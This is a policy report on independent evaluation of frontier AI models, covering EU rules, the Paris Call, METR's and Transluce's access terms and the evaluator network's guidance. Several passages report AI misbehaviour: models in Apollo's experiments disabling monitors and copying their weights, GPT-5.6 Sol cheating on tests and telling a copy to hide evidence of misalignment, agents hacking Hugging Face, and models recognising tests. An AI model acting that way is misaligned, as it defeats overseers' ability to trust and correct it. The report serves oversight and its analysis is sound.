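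A shortage of staff could also limit the AI Office's powers. In 2025 the experts who led work on the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and cited the British institute as a model for recruiting them. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and other groups complained in an open letter that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including test results and the amount of computing used, Uuk reports.

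### Embedded evaluations

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", which is one way to check a company's claims. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as an approach in which qualified outside evaluators get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

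An ordinary evaluator tests the version the company supplies. An embedded evaluator could also examine models that only employees use, read records of past incidents and find out whether engineers changed a model after its tests. This access would be especially useful for evaluating loss of control. A model working on real tasks inside the company is less likely to treat them as a test, and its mistakes may already be in the company's logs.

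Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. The AI Office therefore asks about cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators. It also wants views on who should grade evaluators, what they may publish, when a company could delay or redact a report, and whether the report should show that something is missing. Embedded evaluation is not yet a duty, and the workshop will only collect opinions on it.

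### The code beside the Paris Call

The code is more specific than the Paris Call on nearly every point that matters to an evaluator.

| Question | Paris Call | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| When do outsiders test? | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Before release, with two defined exceptions |
| Who qualifies? | "Qualified independent evaluators", undefined | Evaluators with relevant expertise, good security and no dependence on the company |
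| What access do they get? | Support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | As needed, the model's internals, reasoning and least restricted version |
| What can the public read? | "Non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | A summary by the company, plus whatever evaluators publish |
| What follows a bad result? | No duty to act | No release until the company judges the risk acceptable |

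The code also uses vague terms, such as "adequate" and "appropriate", but its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. If a company did not give evaluators a version of its model without safeguards, it would have to explain how they could measure the risk without that version. Under the Paris Call, the company could simply say that it does not usually share one.

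The Call adds little on access for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, which signed both the Call and the code. Its reference to "existing practices" even helps evaluators here, since those practices now include what the companies accepted in the code. For these companies, the Call mainly adds promises of a common format for results and a public repository, neither of which the code requires. It could also extend good practice to models that they sell elsewhere but keep out of Europe.

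A company that sells no models in the EU has no duties under the Act, so the Call, with all its qualifiers, may be its only promise on outside evaluation. It could still adopt the code's terms as its own standard. The governments that signed the Call could also start from the code if they want to define "appropriate" access, as most of the leading developers have already accepted it.

### Cost and delay

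An outside evaluation lasting 20 business days takes about a month, and a company that waits for a finished model before calling in evaluators could fall that far behind a competitor. The company also has to pay for staff, computing and secure access, which will be harder for a start-up than for Google. Some companies might release models later in Europe or withhold certain ones, which would deprive European users of them without making the models safer elsewhere.

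The code reduces some of the burden on companies. They do not have to repeat assessments that are still valid, and they can share test methods and infrastructure. Smaller firms can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. The exception for similar models covers most minor releases, and the 15-day extension for reports keeps paperwork from delaying a launch.

The cost is also modest compared with that of training. If ten specialists worked for a month at €25,000 each and used €250,000 of computing, the total would be €500,000, or 1% of the cost of a €50 million training run. Testing for several risks would cost several times as much, but a company that can pay for frontier training could still afford it.

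Delay is the more serious objection. Evaluators can start on a nearly finished version while training continues, but then they have not tested the exact version customers will get. Under the code, a company that makes a material change to a model already on sale must also update its assessment before releasing the change. A month's delay is reasonable for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. It is much harder to justify for the hundreds of less advanced models that may soon cross the computing threshold, and the Commission should raise the threshold before they do.

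## Private evaluators and the terms on which companies let them in

Nonprofits and start-ups also test frontier models. Unlike the European Commission, they have no power to demand access before release, so they negotiate terms with each developer. In 2026 several published those terms in detail, which lets readers compare what companies promise outside evaluators with what they get.

### Who the private evaluators are

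The best known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, and earns a little from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies bill for use of their models.

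In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Paris Call, and with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which did not.

Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people who run it. In experiments for its 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo gave models a goal and let them discover that their operators planned to work against it. Some models tried to switch off the software that monitored them, or to copy what they took to be their own weights. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Outsiders know less about its current income than about METR's.

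Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave, including whether they manipulate users. Goodfire, a venture-backed start-up, examines what happens inside a model as it runs. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests for biological misuse.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how an ordinary pre-release evaluation works. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot, begun in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and much non-public information. No law required OpenAI to involve METR again.

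METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it remote access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the pilot and told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR did not publish how many days it had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects figures for other releases. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. All are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives as suitable for most tests. METR delivered preliminary results for GPT-5 on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to fix anything serious before it released the model on 7 August.

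The main test measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it submitted work with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. The result changed enormously depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

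| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

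OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It published the text on 26 June, the day OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners.

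### What METR could not check

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and learned from OpenAI that the model had concealed misbehaviour. In one reported incident, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found OpenAI's reports partly reassuring, because a company that catches and reports clumsy misconduct would probably also catch something worse.

This argument fails if the next model has fewer incidents, because the drop could mean either that the developer has fixed the problem or that the model has learned to avoid the monitoring. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not have. The argument also depends on what the company discloses. METR knew about the internal incidents because OpenAI chose to share them, and it could not count any that OpenAI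 had missed or withheld.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators got some of that deeper access later in the summer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days there. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back when the first data proved inadequate.

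METR's work at Anthropic went further. It examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters for loss of control because a company that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment except free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and read data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

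METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). But METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Paris Call's signatories did not promise even this much disclosure about the findings they withhold.

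The access also let METR contradict the company in public. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from the public report alone.

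### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

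Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

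OpenAI disputes this account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but did not say what the researchers had done.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reason to fire someone who passes trade secrets to an outsider, even an invited one. An employee can also break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The three researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right and whatever the company intended, an engineer who has read the news might now give METR shorter answers.

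### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November, a week after the Paris Call, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. These appointments probably weren't a result of the Call, since Altman had promised access two months before it.

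Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these agreements:

- **Access.** From early December, Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI's staff use. It can read the models' reasoning, selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
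- **Staff.** OpenAI must approve each person, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Money.** Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace.
- **Disputes.** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Publication.** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's committee will receive the full findings.

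The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit on evaluations for loss of control. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing environment, not with a customer, so the public has as much reason to worry about internal models as about products. An assessor who found an internal model hiding its actions could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's access to people is also limited. OpenAI's assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews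 with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request an official statement about something they learned informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilot but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

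### What each kind of access allows

What an evaluator can responsibly conclude depends on what the developer has shared.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model on sale behaves, with its safeguards on | What it could do without them |
| Pre-release version | The same, while the developer can still fix it | Whether customers will get the same version |
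| Version without safeguards | How much help a criminal could get after defeating them | How hard they are to defeat |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model planned an act, misunderstood its task or suspected a test | Whether the reasoning is complete |
| Weights | What further training would add, and what happens inside the model when it deceives | How the company uses the model |
| Internal models, records and staff | How models behave in real work, and whether the company's monitoring and public claims hold up | Whatever the company does not show |

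Evaluators can answer most questions about misuse if they have enough time and a version of the model without safeguards, because they can attempt what a criminal would. Evaluations for loss of control depend more on the last row, because only the company has a record of the model's real work.

A company can also grant one kind of access and refuse another that seems less sensitive. Transluce will work with an unreleased model, but OpenAI has not promised to let it talk to the engineers working nearby.

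### A test that needs no permission

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, is known for public contests in which participants try to make AI models break their rules. An evaluator can also test any product on sale without asking its developer. For example, a tester could give two companies' agents the same 20 scenarios and find that one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%.

A business choosing between these agents can use that result straight away. The second company has no contract that would let it delay an embarrassing result. Both agents also face the same test, which is close to what the Paris Call's signatories want from a common framework.

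Because the score is an average, an agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 19 would also score 1%, if each scenario had the same number of runs. Customers whose work resembles that scenario would have a much less reliable agent than a 1% score would lead them to expect. A tester who needs no permission may still have ties to a developer. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so any Gray Swan result that favoured OpenAI would be more credible if another group reproduced it.

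The larger gaps come from limited access. A tester who uses only public products cannot examine a model before release, remove its safeguards or study one that a company keeps for its own engineers. Developers often hide some or all of a model's reasoning from customers, so the tester may see an honest answer without learning that the model considered cheating and concluded that somebody was watching. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and saw that the model thought about the test environment, which a tester with only the public product would have had to guess.

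### Proposed standards for evaluators

Several groups want to replace these case-by-case deals with common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. If all evaluators did this, readers could easily see which companies had refused access or demanded control over the text of the evaluation report.

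Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Under its own rules, METR could not accept donations from employees of frontier companies.

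The proposal that Brundage and others set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* is the most demanding of these. It makes several requirements:

- **Auditors verify what the company claims.** If a company says it monitors all its internal agents, for example, an auditor would look for agents that the monitoring had missed.
- **They judge the company against relevant standards.** A company could then fail an audit even if everything it had said was true.
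- **They get deep and secure access to non-public information.** The security matters to both sides, because a leak from an auditor could hand a model or a dangerous method to a criminal.
- **They examine the whole organisation.** This includes the AI systems that staff use internally, the protection of secrets, and how managers make decisions about safety. A test of one finished model covers none of these.
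- **They state how much confidence the audit deserves.** The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". It recommends the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the next for the most advanced developers.

The higher levels address the "Volkswagen problem" that Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made cars run cleaner during them. An AI company could give evaluators a better-behaved version of its model, or the model might recognise the test and behave well without the company's help. An auditor who takes unannounced samples from real internal use would be harder to fool in either case.

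METR's work at Anthropic meets part of this standard because it checked a published claim against private data. But it covered only one subject, and Anthropic controlled which evidence was made public. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol falls well short of the standard, as METR's own warning about oversight implies.

Developers are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a company's results, make them more robust and supply missing expertise. It recommends these assessments "where appropriate", a qualifier developers also attached to their promise in the Paris Call. Under AVERI's proposal, a company could not use that phrase to keep auditors out of its internal systems.

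### Who should pay

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. Like Britain's institute, they still depend on the developer for access to its next model. Donors can also influence evaluators, who know that a foundation worried about AI may prefer to support groups that find dangers.

Charitable funding may also not be enough to cover regular audits of every frontier company. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the companies to pool their money in a common fund for independent assessments. Evaluators would then get their income from the fund rather than from the company whose model they were testing. Customers and insurers could also demand audits before they buy or insure AI products. Brundage favours this approach while governments do not require audits.

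An AI company outside the reach of European rules can usually escape scrutiny by cancelling its evaluator's contract. Developers who prefer to pay evaluators directly can reply that financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but a listed company that drops its auditor is still required by law to have an audit. A pooled fund would weaken the threat of cancellation, provided that the companies did not also control who received the money. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, so the Forum would need to give up any say over which evaluators the fund pays.

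## The planned public repository and the network of government institutes

Outside evaluators publish their findings in many places. METR posts reports on its own site, Britain's AI Security Institute writes technical papers, and some results appear only as a few paragraphs in a developer's system card. The signatories of the Paris Call plan to collect their non-sensitive findings in a public repository, in a standard format that lets readers compare them.

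According to the text on Government.nl, the repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Protocols and tools show how to test a model, while assessments and results show what testers found. Tools are easier to share because sharing them doesn't embarrass anyone, so without a firmer list of contents the repository could end up with many tools and few results.

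The signatories set no budget or opening date for the repository and did not choose anyone to run it. As of early December 2026, none of them appeared to have named a host or built anything.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is one plausible host for the repository, since it already publishes reports from AI companies about how they manage risk. Hugging Face signed the Call and has the technical means, but it would be publishing findings about its competitors and about models on its own site. The signatories name only one group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which is made up of government institutes. They recognise that it can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but do not assign it a task.

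### The Network and its members

Governments set up the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members adopted the new name, which drops the word "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

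Canada and France signed the Paris Call. The published lists differ on three other members of the Network. The Dutch government's page includes Britain and Japan, while Technomedia found Kenya on the French list but not Britain or Japan. The United States did not sign, but it has considerable influence in the Network. Its centre, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST also promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. American methods could therefore shape the Paris Call's common format. This could spare OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which already work with CAISI, from reporting the same test in two ways.

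Some states that signed the Call, such as Norway and Bahrain, are not members of the network. A public repository would help such countries most, because they cannot count on seeing results that the institutes share among themselves.

The members have also run tests together. In July 2025 Britain, Singapore and Japan led an exercise on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the exercise's subjects. Joint exercises help make results comparable because, if two institutes get clearly different scores from the same test on the same model, the difference must come from how they ran it.

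### The Network's first guidance

In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul and completed *Best Practice* (2026), their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers automated evaluations that use existing tests. In these evaluations, a model answers a set of questions, and a program, often another language model, marks the answers.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) leaves out most of the tests that matter for the Paris Call. Its exclusions include red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of tendencies, and trials that measure how much a model helps a person. Evaluators need red-teaming and human trials to assess misuse, and tests of tendencies to assess loss of control. Britain's Zero Energy test also falls outside the guidance, because the model acted as an agent. The Network points out that many of the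 recommendations also suit agents, and its members plan to cover agents in more depth next. But a repository that started from this guidance would at first be of little use for assessing loss of control.

The guidance begins by recommending that evaluators write down, before they run a test, why they are testing, exactly what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. For example, an evaluator might use a multiple-choice biology test to find out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A high score shows that the model can answer biology questions, but the evaluator needs separate evidence that such answers would help anyone in a laboratory. The Network also considers preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they receive the model. This makes it harder to pick the most striking measure afterwards.

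Evaluators choosing an existing test should read some of the questions themselves and check how the answers are marked. A test on which every leading model scores 97% can no longer distinguish between them. A test with few questions, or with many similar ones, supports only weak conclusions.

The Network says that marking must be the same for every model, because otherwise the scores reflect the marker, but that prompts may vary, because wording that suits one model can make another look weak. If the aim is to find each model's best performance, evaluators should adapt the prompt to each one. The comparison then depends partly on how much effort they put into each model, so the Network wants them to record every setting they tried and why they kept or dropped it.

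Evaluators who adjust their prompts need separate questions for the final score, because scores on the questions used for tuning can be inflated. The Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the result. With a 200-question test, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune with 150 and report on 45. Reporting on fewer questions makes the score less precise. At a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points on 45 questions, compared with about 6 on all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning.

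During the test, evaluators should start with small runs to catch errors before spending the whole budget. They should run each question several times, because a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to make them most predictable. They should also record whether safeguards were on and which company ran the model. Some providers compress a model to save money, and some limit how much text it can read at once, so the same model may do worse with one provider than with another. An evaluator can catch this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

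Average scores can hide problems, so evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them. The logs may show that a model looked up the answers online, deleted a check it was failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. If another model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. Evaluators should report any remark by the model that it may be in a test, but the Network warns that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

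All this takes time and money, and the Network has not settled which steps a small evaluator could skip. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a partial answer from INESIA, the French institute. INESIA advises evaluators to work out first what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. The repository's designers should keep small evaluators in mind, because a format that required every step from everyone would shut out many universities and nonprofits.

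### How one model can get three scores

In the earlier example of two companies, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the score from 20% to 89%. The score also depends on how successes are counted. Suppose three evaluators give one model the same hacking tasks, and the model again has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. The first evaluator runs each task once and reports a score of about 20%.

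The second evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the evaluator reports 67%. The third also allows five attempts but requires at least three to succeed, and reports 6%.

Readers can convert one of these scores into another only if they know how the successes are spread across the tasks. Another model might solve the same fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. It would also succeed in 20% of single attempts, but extra attempts would not raise its score.

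| How the evaluator scores the tasks | Model that solves every task 20% of the time | Model that always solves one task in five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single attempts that succeed | 20% | 20% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 67% | 20% |
| At least three successes in five attempts | 6% | 20% |

Real models usually fall between these two. A common format should therefore include the number of attempts and successes for each task, so that anyone can calculate all three scores.

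Comparing scores from different methods can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 20% of tasks in single attempts, and a competitor reports that its model solved 50% of the same tasks within five attempts. If the competitor's model is equally likely to solve each task, it needs a success rate of only about 13% per attempt to reach 50%, so it is the weaker model even though its published score makes it look far more dangerous.

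The most relevant score depends on what the evaluation is for. One success in five attempts is enough for a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed, but single-attempt results matter more if the first failure sets off an alarm. A business that wants reliable work may care most about the majority score. The Network asks evaluators to choose the method that fits their purpose and to state it clearly, and gives worst-case figures as an example for assessing risk.

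### What one record might contain

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's institute proposes that every evaluation report give at least the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The table below illustrates how a repository record could meet this proposed minimum. The model and all the figures are invented.

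| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into small company networks when told to? |
| Model | Model X, pre-release version of 3 March, safeguards off |
| Version on sale | Trained further after the test; no repeat test |
| Evaluator | Government institute; the developer paid for computing |
| Access | Remote connection and full written reasoning for 15 working days; no weights |
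| Test | 100 hacking tasks, version 2.1; 70 tasks are secret |
| Elicitation | Prompts tuned on separate tasks; highest reasoning setting; limit of $50 per attempt |
| Runs | Five per task, 500 in total |
| Result | Solved 41 of 100 tasks at least once (95% confidence interval: 32–51%); 18% of single attempts succeeded |
| Problems | Cheating in 6 runs, counted as failures; the model mentioned a possible test in 60 runs |
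| Withheld | Attack methods from two tasks, because the weaknesses are still open; the evaluator decided; next review on 1 September |

The confidence interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. The interval does not cover mistakes such as a poor prompt or a faulty marking program, so a record also needs the rows on elicitation and problems.

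A record should also state whether the evaluator tested a model or a whole product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models. A bank's chatbot, for example, might have added filters that could make it safer than the underlying model, but also access to customers' accounts, which could make it more dangerous.

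A fixed format may lead developers to focus on whatever figure it displays most prominently. Canada's institute warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage this kind of gaming. It expects evaluators to use templates more, such as one CAISI has produced, but wants reporting to stay flexible.

### What existing collections lack

The closest equivalent to the planned repository is a set of company reports that grew out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The OECD launched the reporting system in February 2025 (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*), and 19 organisations took part in the first round (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*). The OECD publishes their answers in full, and anyone can search them by keyword, country or period. In May 2026 it introduced a shorter version of the system to attract smaller companies,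 which it invites to update their reports every year (OECD 2026).

These reports describe what companies do and contain no common test results. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects of the questionnaire, including how a company identifies risks, protects information and governs itself. A company might write that it invites outside experts to look for cyber misuse without saying what they found. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not certify participants.

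Still, the reports have the advantage of being public, whereas under the European Union's system companies send most of their evidence to the AI Office in confidence. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison of the two by the French group CeSIA. It found that 80% of the Hiroshima questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the rules at least partly. A company that has already prepared evidence for the AI Office could therefore publish some of it with little extra work, either in a Hiroshima report or in a Paris Call repository with a similar format.

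The OECD also keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. A typical entry, the OECD's *AI red team service*, describes what a red-teaming service covers, which helps people looking for a tester but gives no information about any model. Britain's free testing software, Inspect, comes with many public tests and helps evaluators run them consistently, but its users decide whether and where to publish the results.

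Epoch AI, a research group, collects results and runs well-known public tests on many models itself, which removes much of the variation between evaluators. However, public tests rarely cover dangerous subjects in depth, and they can lose their value. Epoch now marks *SWE-bench Verified*, one of the best-known tests, as "Flawed".

### Test questions that secrecy protects

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each, a model has to repair a real fault, and a program then checks whether the repair works. After OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, developers commonly reported a new model's score on it when they released the model.

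In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test was no longer useful for measuring the best models. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions in their training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or roughly 82 of the test's 500 problems, had checks it considered likely to reject correct repairs. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

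Publishing these programming problems did damage by letting them into the training data, even though nobody could use the problems to hurt anyone. A signatory of the Paris Call could therefore reasonably count test questions as sensitive. Canada's institute recommends keeping a large part of any test secret, since developers can also use the published part to generate similar questions for training. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. If it scores 85% on the public questions and 60% on equally hard secret ones, it has probably learned the public ones.

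Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI found the faulty checks by reading the problems and the repairs that models had submitted. If the problems had been secret, the test's owner might have marked correct answers as wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. A second evaluator should therefore inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. The questions can be published once the owner stops using the test.

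The repository's managers would also have to revisit old records. A score from 2025 may be recorded accurately but still mislead readers who do not know that the test was later found to be faulty.

### Findings that could hurt outsiders

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December are much more sensitive because they are flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company separately found such flaws while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

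They did publish enough for people to act on. They said the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards sooner. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Developers can often fix a weak safeguard within days, and the tester can then publish the method. But replacing cryptography across banks, hospitals and phones takes years, and until then a published method could help criminals read private messages or forge digital signatures. The companies were right to withhold their method. Their announcement supports the argument that signatories can usually publish a conclusion without the dangerous details, since defenders knew what to do from the warning alone.

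The announcement gives little information about what AI models can do. It omits which models the researchers used, how much of the work the models did, and how much time and computing it took. Some of these details could help an attacker estimate the effort needed to repeat the discovery, but the date of the discovery would also show how long the companies waited before warning the public. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the flaws to the US government promptly, and outsiders cannot check this. The companies also gave no date for publishing more.

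Both companies had signed the Paris Call four weeks earlier, and the findings came from tests of their own models. Yet they decided "what to disclose and when" in close consultation with the US government, which has not signed. A developer's home government is likely to have more say over the disclosure of the most serious findings than any group of foreign signatories.

### Who should decide what stays secret

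A developer knows which details are trade secrets, but it has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. An outside evaluator has less reason to hide one, though it may worry about losing access to the next model and may not recognise a hazard outside its own field. A government's security agencies know more about threats, but they may want to keep a weakness secret to use it for spying or to protect a national company. A joint panel would balance these interests, but it would work more slowly, and each extra member could leak a dangerous method.

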